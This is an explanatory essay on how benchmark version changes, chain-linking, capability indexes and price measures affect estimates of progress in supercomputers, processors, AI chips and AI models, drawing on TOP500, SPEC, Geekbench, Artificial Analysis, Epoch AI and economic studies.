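In June 2026, a Chinese machine called LineShine entered the list in first place with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of the American El Capitan with 1.809. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) calls it a "previously unlisted system". A chart of the fastest listed supercomputer shows a 22% jump that month. But the submission date shows only when the owner decided to publish, and the machine may have been running for some time. Experts told Reuters, in *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), that the result might reflect China's wish to demonstrate self-sufficiency more than its position in AI. On a related test that allows the lower precision common in AI work, LineShine came fourth, with less than half of El Capitan's speed.

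One submission doesn't fill the gap in the rest of the list. In November 2026, TOP500 (2026) noted that China had reported no other big system. Only 27 of the 500 machines were new, the lowest number ever. This could mean that institutions are building fewer supercomputers or that more of them are keeping new machines off the list, and the rankings alone aren't enough to tell which. A forecaster can still use the rankings to follow machines from countries and institutions that submit regularly. To compare China's total computing power with America's, she would need evidence that doesn't depend on owners' willingness to publish, such as chip sales or electricity use.

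## What happens when a benchmark changes version

The TOP500 has ranked machines by the same kind of calculation since 1993, but most benchmarks change more often. SPEC has replaced its processor suite six times since SPEC89, Primate Labs released Geekbench 7 in July 2026, and MLPerf's list of tests changes between rounds.

Makers usually have good reasons to revise a benchmark, such as tasks that have become outdated or too easy. For Geekbench 6, Primate Labs introduced photographs of 12 to 48 megapixels, the sizes that modern phones take (MacRumors, *Primate Labs Launches Geekbench 6 Benchmarking Suite*, 2023). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, averages several benchmarks to produce its Intelligence Index. In June 2026 it dropped one of them, IFBench, because of saturation, meaning that the best scores had become too high to separate strong models (Artificial Analysis,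 2026).

Other revisions correct errors. Until September 2026, the same index failed any program that ran for more than 60 seconds on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, even if the program's answer was right. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds, which can raise a model's score without any change in the model. Makers also revise benchmarks to stop cheating, as Futuremark did with build 330 of 3DMark03.

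Revising a benchmark helps buyers. Someone choosing a laptop in 2026 wants to know how it handles today's video calls, and rarely needs to compare it with a laptop from 2016. But the revision also ends one series of scores and starts another, which makes it harder for forecasters to compare results over time.

### A new scale or a new test

Some revisions only change the scale. Geekbench 6 set 2,500 points as the score of an Intel Core i7-12700, while Geekbench 7 uses an AMD Ryzen 7 7700, according to Notebookcheck's *Geekbench 7 launches with CUDA support and a major multi-core overhaul*. When scores are geometric means, as SPEC's are, changing the baseline processor doesn't affect the ratios between products' scores.

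Introducing new tasks changes what a benchmark's score measures, and so does changing how the old tasks are averaged. Suppose product A scores 80 and 40 on two tasks, and product B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 55. If the benchmark's maker gives the second task three quarters of the weight, B leads by 57.5 to 50, although neither the tasks nor the products have changed.

The usual way to join two versions is chain-linking, which economists also use for price indexes. Someone runs both versions on the same product, P, and calculates

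k = P's score on the new version / P's score on the old version

Any other product X then gets a score on the old scale:

linked score of X = X's score on the new version / k

Converting scores between versions with a single factor k works if k is the same for every product. It is the same when only the baseline changes, at least if the scores are geometric means. It generally isn't when the tasks change, because some products will be better at the new tasks than others. Converting a series across several versions requires multiplying the factors, which also multiplies their errors.

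### Linking Geekbench 6 to Geekbench 7

Geekbench 7 changed its baseline, its tasks and its multi-core scoring. For example, it added tests of video encoding and live captions, and took the web browser test out of the multi-core score. In a post quoted in Wynne's *Geekbench 7 has been released*, John Poole of Primate Labs explained that browsers run on one core or make only light use of several. Geekbench 6 had also overhauled the multi-core score in 2023, so "multi-core" has meant something different in each of the last three versions.

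Signal65, a commercial test lab, ran both versions on four laptops, three times each. The table gives the factor k for each laptop, based on Signal65's *Geekbench 7 Analysis and Early Results* (2026).

| Chip | k, single-core | k, multi-core |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| Apple M5 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| AMD Ryzen AI 9 465 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| Intel Core Ultra X9 388H | 0.90 | 0.98 |

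If only the baseline had changed, all four factors in a column would be equal, apart from measurement error. Signal65 treats differences of about 2% as noise, so the Apple and Intel multi-core factors may well be the same. The Snapdragon laptop's factor is clearly different. Its multi-core score rose from 19,764 to 22,871 while Intel's fell slightly, so the ratio of its score to Intel's grew by about 18% when the version changed.

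Signal65 attributes the Snapdragon's gain to its many cores, since the new score gives more weight to work that spreads well across cores. That is probably part of the reason, but Intel's 16-core chip lost ground while AMD's 10-core chip gained. The lab also describes the Snapdragon as a 12-core chip, which is doubtful because the chip's score is within 1% of the average that Primate Labs supplied to Notebookcheck for an 18-core Snapdragon X2 Elite.

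The individual tests don't fully explain the single-core factors either. The new video decoding test strongly favours the two Arm-based chips. Apple's M5, for example, scored 5,040 on it, compared with 2,899 for AMD's chip. But the Arm chips lost the most in the overall single-core score, so other changes must have more than offset their advantage in video decoding.

A forecaster's estimate of growth depends a good deal on which machine links the two versions. Suppose a typical laptop scored 10,000 on Geekbench 6 in 2023 and its successor scores 30,000 on Geekbench 7 in 2028. Linking through the Snapdragon laptop converts the 30,000 to about 25,900 on the old scale, which implies growth of 21% a year. Linking through the Intel laptop gives about 30,600, or 25% a year. A single bad link distorts estimated annual growth less in a longer series. An error of 18% adds about 3.4% to each year's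 growth factor over five years, but only 0.8% over twenty.

A better link would use many machines and take the geometric mean of their factors. For these four laptops the multi-core mean is 1.05, with a standard error of about 3.5%. That error understates the uncertainty, because Signal65 tested one machine per chip and did not pick the chips at random. All four laptops are also recent, so they are weak evidence about how a laptop from 2016 would have scored on Geekbench 7. Still, ignoring the change of version can be far worse than using a rough link. The research group AI Impacts once encountered a fivefold gap between versions of Geekbench.

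### Joining three versions of SPEC CPU

Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton, economists at the University of Cambridge, asked in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) whether slower progress in computing could explain the slowdown in productivity growth since the mid-2000s. They joined results from three versions of the SPEC CPU benchmark, CPU2000, CPU2006 and CPU2017, to cover more than two decades. They joined the results separately for four scores: speed (one copy of a program) and rate (many copies at once), each for integer and floating-point programs. Floating-point arithmetic handles numbers with fractions, as in weather models.

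The researchers linked versions of the benchmark through machines that had results on both. A Cisco server, for instance, scored 83 for integer speed on the 2006 version and 9.86 on the 2017 version, so they multiplied every 2017 score by 83/9.86 to put it on the 2006 scale. They then removed outliers, matched processors to their prices when new, adjusted those prices for inflation and fitted a trend that could change slope in 2005 and 2015.

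Performance rose roughly a hundredfold from 2000, but always more slowly than Moore's law. Growth in speed scores slowed around 2005, when higher clock speeds began to make chips too hot, and growth in rate scores slowed around 2015. The next table shows the yearly change in the cost of a given amount of computing. Coyle and Hampton report these rates as base-10 logarithms, so a listed decline of 25.4 means a fall of 44% a year.

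| Period | Integer rate | Integer speed | Floating-point rate | Floating-point speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | −44% | −22% | −45% | −30% |
| 2005–2015 | −22% | −13% | −21% | −17% |
| 2015–2022 | −11% | −5% | −9% | +15% |

The 5% fall in the last row is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Over the whole period, the cost fell by a factor of about 100, or nearly 1,000 when measured with the rate scores. Coyle and Hampton concluded that a shortage of computing power was not what held productivity back.

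The odd result is that the cost of floating-point speed rose 15% a year after 2015. The suggested explanation is that demand from AI and other heavy computing pushed up prices, along with supply problems from 2020. But the conversion between the 2006 and 2017 versions of the benchmark looks suspicious. For the same Cisco server, one point on the 2017 version corresponds to 8.4 points on the 2006 version for integer speed, 9.6 for integer rate and 7.2 for floating-point rate, but only 1.3 (153 divided by 116) for floating-point speed.

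A likely reason is that SPEC CPU2017 allows a tester to spread each floating-point speed program over many cores, which greatly raises the score of a server with dozens of cores but does little for a chip with a few. If so, a conversion factor taken from the server is too low for smaller chips, and using it to convert their 2017 scores makes them look slower than they were.

The timing fits this explanation better than it fits the supply problems. Coyle and Hampton checked their results using different break points and found that the cost of floating-point speed rose by 23% a year between 2013 and 2017, the year the new version came out, and fell slightly afterwards. A faulty link would produce this sort of jump. But the other three costs also stopped falling, or nearly did, over the same period, so one bad factor is probably not the only cause of the slowdown.

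However, the comparison with the official US price index for chips depends on whether floating-point speed is included. The average of all four costs fell by 3.2% a year after 2015, almost exactly as fast as the index. Without floating-point speed, the average fell by 8.6% a year, much faster than the index.

Coyle and Hampton warn that their assumption of a constant ratio between versions may not hold, particularly over long periods, and that some linking machines ran different operating systems under different versions. They also quote SPEC's advice that no formula can convert results for all systems. SPEC instead encourages licensees to run new versions on old machines, which would give a forecaster many links to compare. Their other main caveat is that most SPEC results come from powerful servers, so the trend may not describe personal computers or phones.

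The findings also depend on which kinds of chip are counted. After 2015, the price of a given amount of computing power from graphics chips fell by about 17% a year, measured by peak performance (a calculated maximum speed). Including ordinary processors gives a fall of 4% to 17% a year, depending on how quickly one assumes people switched to graphics chips.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

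AI indexes change much faster than SPEC. Version 3.0 of the Intelligence Index, from September 2025, averaged ten tests. By the end of October 2026, Artificial Analysis had removed or replaced all ten, and only two had direct successors in the index. The current version, 5.0.1, replaced 5.0 in November 2026 after a correction to the grading of one physics test. It averages nine tests, and office work, coding, science and general knowledge each get a quarter of the weight.

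The highest score was 73 at the end of 2025, 50 in January 2026, 63 in August, 53 in September and 58 in October. Both drops came with a new version of the benchmark. The blogger datamager (2026) noticed the same problem over a different period, when the top score fell from 69 to 61 while OpenAI's best model went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

Models scored on two versions show how much of this comes from the tests. The version 3.0 scores below come from AIgazine's *AI model index shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 leading*, and the 4.0 scores from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. The rest come from Artificial Analysis's announcements of its July 2026 scores for version 4.1, its September results for 4.3 and its October launch of 5.0.

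| Model | Older version | Newer version | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 (v3.0) | 50 (v4.0) | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 (v3.0) | 49 (v4.0) | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 (v3.0) | 48 (v4.0) | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (v4.1) | 50 (v4.3) | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 (v4.1) | 47 (v4.3) | 0.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (v4.3) | 57 (v5.0) | 1.08 |
| GLM-5.3 | at least 42 (v4.3) | 32 (v5.0) | at most 0.76 |

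Within each change of version, k is nearly constant among the leading models, but chain-linking can still misstate the scores of other models. Between versions 4.3 and 5.0, GPT-6 Astra gained 4 points while GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, lost at least 10. Chain-linking through GPT-6 Astra would convert GLM-5.3's 32 points on version 5.0 into about 30 on version 4.3, far below the 42 or more it actually scored.

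The change also affected a widely discussed comparison, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader, which was 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5.0. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot had announced but not yet released its weights. Counting only released weights, the gap was 26 points. A reader who saw the 3-point and 12-point figures a month apart could easily conclude that open developers had fallen further behind in that month.

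The change in the gap is more likely to come from a heavier weighting of difficult science and knowledge questions, on which these open models are weaker, than from the exposure of contaminated scores. Artificial Analysis did raise the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 45% to 60%, which could have exposed contamination, but the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks are public. Whether 3 or 12 points is the better estimate depends on what the models will be used for.

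Some revisions have smaller effects. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth. Most scores moved by less than a point, although one rose by 2.7. The company regrades models after such changes, so the scores on its website are comparable with one another but not with scores copied from it before the change. It also delayed some updates to keep the index stable while developers launched major models.

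A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by comparing models within one version. On version 4.3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53, a gain of 6 points. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 on version 4.1 with GPT-6 Astra's 53 on version 4.3 would instead show a 6-point drop. For comparisons over longer periods, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5.0, which puts old and new models on one continuous scale.

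### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model at launch scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It also solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

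If 97.6% is the share of problems solved in a single run, the revised tier has 41 or 42 problems, since no other total up to 50 gives that figure. Epoch AI must then have cut or set aside at least eight of the original 50. Suppose it cut eight because their answers were wrong, so no model could get them right. A score of 5% on the original tier would become 6% on the revised one, and a score of 82%, or 41 problems, would become 97.6%.

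On that assumption, the revision barely changes scores at the start of the trend but raises them by about 16 points at the end. The rise from 5% is large either way. But a forecaster with only the original tier might have seen scores level off at 84% and concluded that progress had stalled, as could have happened with SWE-bench Verified.

When a revision only removes problems, chain-linking is unnecessary. Anyone with the results for each problem can recalculate the old scores without the removed problems. This requires no assumption about ratios, and it works for any benchmark whose makers publish results for each problem.

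### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Dropping items doesn't help when a benchmark is saturated and its successor has no questions in common with it. Epoch AI's approach is to estimate how difficult each benchmark is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which Epoch AI uses in its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index. It resembles item response theory, the statistics that examination boards use to keep scores comparable when the questions change. For a model m and a benchmark b, the equation is

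expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so the researchers have to fix the scale by convention.

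If an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 1, a model with a capability of 1 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A later model with a capability of 4 should score 98% and 73%. If a third model has only a score of 95% on the hard benchmark, its capability is 3 + ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 5.9, even though nobody tested it on the easy one.

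Like chain-linking, the method connects benchmarks through models tested on both, and it needs enough of those models. But it doesn't assume a constant ratio between scores on the two benchmarks. The easy benchmark can stop separating models while the hard one still does. A steeper benchmark, where scores rise faster with ability, can also raise a strong model's score while lowering a weak one's, as happened to GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3.

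Using one number to describe a model's ability on every benchmark assumes that a model ahead on one test will be ahead on all of them, apart from chance. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model that Artificial Analysis had measured, while GPT-6 Astra scored 59%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Kimi scored 34%. The tests have only 66 and 70 tasks respectively, so Kimi's lead on the first could be luck, but its 29-point deficit on the second is unlikely to be. A single capability number for Kimi has to be a compromise between the two results.

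The curve also runs from 0 to 100%, but real benchmark scores often can't, because faulty tasks can lower the maximum well below 100% and guessing can raise the minimum well above zero. Errors near the top affect capability estimates the most. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 53% means a gain in capability of 0.12, while going from 95% to 98% means a gain of 0.95, nearly eight times as much. A few bad questions can therefore distort the estimates for the strongest models, unless results from harder benchmarks help to constrain them.

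Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian version of the model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The uncertainty can be considerable, as in an earlier table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154 points with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. When datamager revises its own scale, it instead keeps old models' scores fixed and adjusts only the difficulty of new tests. This keeps a chart tidy but doesn't make the old scores more accurate.

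Epoch AI's estimate of how fast algorithms are improving agrees with earlier work, which counts in favour of its method. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, calls the method an early attempt and notes that its test for faster progress looks for a single sudden change, while a real acceleration might be gradual. Google DeepMind funded the research and took part in it, and DeepMind's own models appear in the index.

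For forecasting, the size of the gaps between models' scores matters as much as their ranking. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. Progress on METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both measures show progress accelerating, but by different amounts, and Epoch's figure depends on its statistical model having spaced old and new systems correctly.

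An economic study suggests that spacing can be fragile. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar statistical model to put AI systems on one quality scale, and estimated that the price of a given quality was falling by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of the systems (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998), but it changed the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original estimate.

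## Estimating the growth of computing power from product benchmarks

Forecasters who study AI often care less about how fast a chip is than about how much computing a dollar buys. The amount of computation that goes into training a model is roughly

computation = spending on chips × performance per dollar × running time × share of the chips' speed actually used

If performance per dollar doubles, a company can do twice the computation on the same budget. According to Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI might become affordable to train assumed that performance per dollar would be doubling about every 2.5 years around 2025.

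A thousandfold fall in the price of computing takes 12 years if the price falls tenfold every 4 years, but 36 years if it falls tenfold every 12. To estimate how fast the price falls, forecasters have had to combine whatever benchmark scores and prices they could find. AI Impacts tried several times, using benchmarks made for shoppers.

### Geekbench and PassMark

Bergal, in *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price*, estimated for AI Impacts how quickly ordinary processors had become better value. The method had five steps:

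1. Take the multi-core scores from Geekbench 5's public chart of processors.
2. Look up each processor's release date and price on WikiChip and Wikipedia, using a script to extract some of the tables.
3. Adjust the prices for inflation and divide each score by the price.
4. For each release year from 2006 to 2019, find the 95th percentile, the value that only the best 5% of processors exceed.
5. Fit a curve to these yearly values.

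The fitted exponential curve rises by about 16% a year, or tenfold in roughly 16 years. A straight line also fitted the data well, but Bergal chose the exponential because computing prices have more commonly followed one. The choice matters mainly for forecasts. At 16% a year, performance per dollar grows eightfold in 14 years. Another 14 years of exponential growth would bring it to 64 times the starting value, while a straight line would reach only 15 times.

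The 95th percentile is a compromise between the average and the maximum. Anyone buying computing power in bulk will look for the best value, so an average over all processors would be too low. But the best value in a scraped table is often an error. AI Impacts had noticed in earlier data that the highest values appeared and disappeared, whereas a real bargain from 2012 should usually still have been on sale in 2013.

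Using Geekbench 5 for every processor avoids the problem of joining versions, but a processor from 2006 appears on the chart only if somebody ran a benchmark from 2019 on it. The old processors on the chart are therefore ones that people still used, and if these were the better ones, the estimate of growth is too low. Bergal also cautions that it is unclear how closely the estimate should agree with earlier studies. Those studies found that computing became ten times cheaper every 5.6 or 7.7 years between 1940 and 2008, depending on the measure, but neither measure was a Geekbench score.

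AI Impacts (2017) checked whether computing was still getting ten times cheaper every four years, as it had for about 25 years. One source was PassMark's list of the 50 graphics cards with the best value. AI Impacts collected old copies of the page from the Internet Archive and took the 95th percentile from each. PassMark points per dollar had doubled every 3.7 years, which is 21% a year, or tenfold in 12 years. Calculated speeds from Wikipedia gave a similar estimate of 10 to 16 years for a tenfold improvement.

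The researchers reported that they would run a calculation, get an unbelievable result and search for the error behind it. They warned that any remaining errors were likely to be ones that made the results look believable, because nobody had looked for those. Twice, the same benchmark gave substantially different answers at different times, apparently because its makers had updated it. In PassMark's processor data, the highest values dropped suddenly at one point, and the researchers suspected a small change to the benchmark. They also found fivefold gaps between versions of Geekbench and decided that it was less useful for fine-grained estimates.

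Grace (2017), writing about the project on AI Impacts' blog, called the search for prices and speeds "a real mess". She also explained why such poor data mattered less in older charts of computing progress. If a trend covers fifteen orders of magnitude, it hardly matters that each point is accurate only to within three. But in a study of the last few years, errors that large could hide all of the progress.

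### How much an error in the scores matters

This can be made exact. Suppose true performance per dollar starts at P and grows at a rate g, and that published scores are too high by a factor f. The measured value in year t is

M(t) = f × P × (1 + g)^t

The factor f cancels from one year to the next, so a constant error leaves the growth rate alone, as in the laptop example. The error does change the date at which the measured series reaches a given level, which comes too early by

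ln f / ln(1 + g) years

In 2003, Nvidia's drivers inflated a 3DMark03 score by 24%. At 16% annual growth, an error of that size equals about 1.5 years of growth (ln 1.24 / ln 1.16), and a fivefold gap between versions equals about 11 years. With faster growth of 49% a year, the same two errors would equal about six months and four years.

Changing f shifts the forecast dates only if the target comes from a source other than the benchmark, such as an estimate of how many operations per second a human brain performs. A forecaster who wants to know when chips will offer ten times today's score per dollar can ignore f, because it raises the target and the measurements equally.

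An error that grows does change the rate. If the factor builds up evenly from 1 to f over T years, the measured growth rate is

(1 + g) × f^(1/T) − 1

The table shows the measured rate when the true rate is 16%.

| Error builds up over | Scores end up 24% too high | Scores end up five times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 21% | 60% |
| 14 years | 18% | 30% |
| 50 years | 16.5% | 20% |

These figures depend only on the first and last years. An error can have a larger effect on a trend line fitted to all the years. If the whole error occurs in a single jump halfway through the series, it changes the line's slope, on a logarithmic scale, 1.5 times as much as it changes the slope between the first and last years. A 24% jump in the middle of a 14-year series would raise the estimated annual growth rate from 16% to almost 19%.

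Bergal's series is so long that vendors would have to inflate scores far more than Nvidia did in 2003 to change the overall trend. Carelessly joining two versions of a benchmark could distort the trend far more than such inflation. The 2017 study was more vulnerable to both problems because it concerned only the last few years.

### Peak performance and precision

Many studies of hardware trends avoid benchmarks altogether and use peak performance. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the number of arithmetic units on a chip by the operations each can do per clock cycle and by the number of cycles per second. Nvidia's K40m, for example, has 15 blocks of 64 units for its most exact arithmetic. Each unit does two operations per cycle, at 745 million cycles per second:

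15 × 64 × 2 × 745 million = 1.43 trillion operations per second

Driver tuning can't inflate a chip's theoretical peak performance, and the figure is available for a wider range of chips than any single benchmark covers. But real programs run slower than the peak because the chip's arithmetic units spend time waiting for data. Nvidia also bases its figures on a "boost" clock speed that a chip can sustain only for a limited time.

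AI Impacts assumed that peak figures exceed actual speed by a roughly constant factor, which would leave the trend unaffected. There is some reason to doubt this. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed at 16-bit arithmetic grew by 62% a year, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can reach the chip, grew by only 23%. A program that mostly waits for memory would have sped up at roughly the lower rate, so the ratio of peak to actual speed would have widened over time.

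Peak speed also depends on precision. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits per number ("double precision"), graphics mostly uses 32 ("single precision"), and AI models can usually use 16 ("half precision") or fewer. Shorter numbers need less chip space and memory, so halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Since 2017, Nvidia's chips have also contained tensor cores, units that only multiply and add tables of numbers, the operations AI relies on.

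AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found that the price of computing fell at very different rates depending on the type of operation. The study combined peak speeds with 38,138 prices of 352 graphics chips that PassMark had recorded from online shops. The price of a given amount of computing was falling tenfold every 17 years in single precision, every 10 years in half precision and every 5 years for half-precision multiply-and-add operations, which include those done by tensor cores. A tenfold fall in n years means that performance per dollar grows by 10^(1/n) − 1 a year, or about 14%, 26% and 58% in these three cases. The last figure is sensitive to rounding, because the study's more detailed estimate of 4.5 years gives 67%.

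AI Impacts reports yearly falls in price, which look smaller than the equivalent gains in computing power per dollar. If the price falls by a fraction d, a dollar buys 1/(1 − d) times as much, so a 13% fall is a 15% gain, but a 40% fall is a 67% gain. A reader who compares one study's price falls with another's gains can wrongly conclude that the studies disagree.

AI Impacts suggested that half-precision performance may have been "catching up" as designers gave it more of the chip, which cannot continue once it has most of the space. The opposite had happened to double-precision performance, which had not improved per dollar for five years in the 2017 data. A forecaster who relied on that measure would have concluded that graphics chips had stopped improving.

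Using launch prices instead of shop prices also shortened the estimated time for a tenfold improvement in single precision from 17 years to 12.5, or from about 14% to 20% growth a year. Epoch AI later estimated single-precision growth at 33% a year, based on 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. Its estimate was higher partly because it fitted a line to every chip, while AI Impacts followed the cheapest computing on sale. When Epoch AI used only the best-value chip of each month, its estimate fell to 26%. It found no significant difference between single and half precision, and argued that AI Impacts' fastest trend relied on too few data points.

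### Estimates for AI chips

The more recent studies focus on chips that companies buy for AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's datacenter chips grew by 31% a year for 32-bit calculations and 41% for 16-bit ones. The 16-bit figure rises to 50% if it includes sparsity, a feature that can double the speed when at least two numbers in every group of four are zero. Whether a model can use sparsity depends on the model's data.

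The 41% figure combines 32-bit speeds for older chips with 16-bit speeds for newer ones, because Nvidia's chips had no special hardware for 16-bit arithmetic until 2016. That hardware, and then tensor cores, raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. People training AI models did benefit from this gain, but spread over 18 years it contributes about 14% a year by itself, and designers can't introduce tensor cores a second time. The price data are also weak, because Nvidia rarely announces an official price and large customers negotiate their own deals. The team had to leave about a third of the chips out of its per-dollar estimates.

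Epoch AI has since calculated the average performance per dollar of AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It measures performance by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the number of bits each operation uses, as US export rules also do. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits scores the same either way, so shorter numbers alone don't count as progress. Epoch AI then divides the total performance of the chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them. By this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

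The fitted growth rate of 49% a year combines two different periods. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, average performance per dollar was about 2.5 times as high at the end as at the start, which is growth of 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because most of the gain came in one jump around the middle. The data include only one change of chip generation, so it is hard to say how much of this growth rate will last.

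The average also depends on whose chips people buy. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. If Google's share of spending grew, the average would rise even if no chip improved.

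The estimates so far are:

| Source | Measure of performance | Period | Growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergal | Geekbench 5, multi-core | 2006–2020 | 16% a year |
| AI Impacts | PassMark, graphics cards | up to 2017 | 21% |
| AI Impacts | Peak, 32-bit | 2011–2020 | 14% |
| AI Impacts | Peak, 16-bit | 2015–2020 | 26% |
| AI Impacts | Peak, 16-bit multiply-and-add | 2015–2020 | 58% |
| Epoch AI | Peak, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% |
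| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Peak, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Peak, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% |
| Epoch AI | Peak × bits, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% |

At the lowest of these rates, a thousandfold improvement takes about 51 years, and at the highest it takes 15. Most of that range comes from the choice of chips, precision and prices. The most relevant figures for a forecast about training AI models are those for datacenter chips at 16 bits or fewer, which are roughly 40% to 50% a year. Bergal's 16% is less relevant because it describes processors that do little AI training.

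### Huang's law

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, predicts much faster progress. In one version, graphics chips improve 25-fold every five years, or 90% a year. In 2024, Nvidia presented a version in which AI computing had improved a thousandfold in eight years, which Del Sozzo and colleagues put at 138% a year.

The 2024 version compares 19 trillion operations per second on a P100 chip from 2016 with 20,000 trillion on a B200. But the P100's operations use 16-bit numbers, while the B200's use 4-bit numbers and assume sparsity. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for about a factor of 4, and sparsity for another factor of 2:

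20,000 / 19 = 1,053 ≈ 4 × 2 × 132

The remaining factor of 132 is still impressive, at 84% a year. But this is the gain per chip, and the prices of Nvidia's top chips rose by about 23% a year over the longer period that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied. Dividing 1.84 by 1.23 gives growth of about 50% a year per dollar, in line with the other estimates for AI chips. That figure still includes the one-off gain from tensor cores, which the P100 didn't have.

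Huang's law is a fair description of how the speed of the fastest arithmetic Nvidia sold has grown, and developers do benefit from that speed if their models work with 4-bit numbers. Like MLPerf times, though, it is a poor basis for a forecast, because some of the growth came from using fewer bits per number, and 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

### The dispute over Intel's prices

Economists have disagreed just as widely about ordinary processors. The official US Producer Price Index showed processor prices falling by only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013, after much steeper falls a decade earlier. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) estimated the fall at 42% a year.

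The official index follows the price of the same chip from one period to the next. This worked while Intel cut the prices of old chips whenever it released better ones. Every desktop chip that Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012 did. If Intel sells a new, faster chip at the same price as an old one without cutting the old chip's price, buyers get more for their money but the index does not change.

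Byrne and colleagues used hedonic regression, a method that separates changes in price from changes in quality. Their measure of quality was the SPEC score, specifically the geometric mean of a chip's integer and floating-point speed scores. For each pair of neighbouring years, they fitted

ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × D

where D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient d gives the change in price for a chip with the same score. Between 2009 and 2010, d was −0.438, and e^−0.438 is 0.65, so such a chip became 35% cheaper.

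Each regression uses scores from a single SPEC suite, so the method also doesn't need a factor for converting between the 2000 and 2006 suites, like the one Coyle and Hampton calculated from machines tested on both.

When Byrne and colleagues replaced the SPEC score with a list of the chips' technical characteristics, such as clock speed, number of cores and memory, they got a very different answer:

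| Yearly change in price | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality measured by SPEC scores | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Quality measured by characteristics | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

Clock speeds stopped rising around 2004, and Byrne and colleagues argue that characteristics such as clock speed miss the other ways Intel made its chips faster. A SPEC score measures the performance a user gets, however the engineers achieved it. But Byrne and colleagues' average of 42% depends heavily on the estimated fall of 64% between 2010 and 2011. Without that year, the average is about 32%.

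In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020), Kenneth Flamm, an economist who also worked on the study of Nvidia's chips, reached the opposite conclusion. He used a longer list of characteristics, including the generation of the chip's design. His index fell by only 3.5% a year from November 2010 to July 2014, slightly less than the official index.

Flamm objects to using the SPEC score alone mainly because a chip's price reflects its production cost as well as its speed. Two chips with the same score can have different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, and so different costs. In a market he simulated, prices for a given quality fell by $10, but a regression on speed alone estimated a fall of $75. This shows that the error can be large under the conditions he chose, but not how large it is for Intel. A replication by Sawyer and So, which Flamm cites, provides better evidence. They added characteristics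 to the SPEC regression and found much smaller falls in price.

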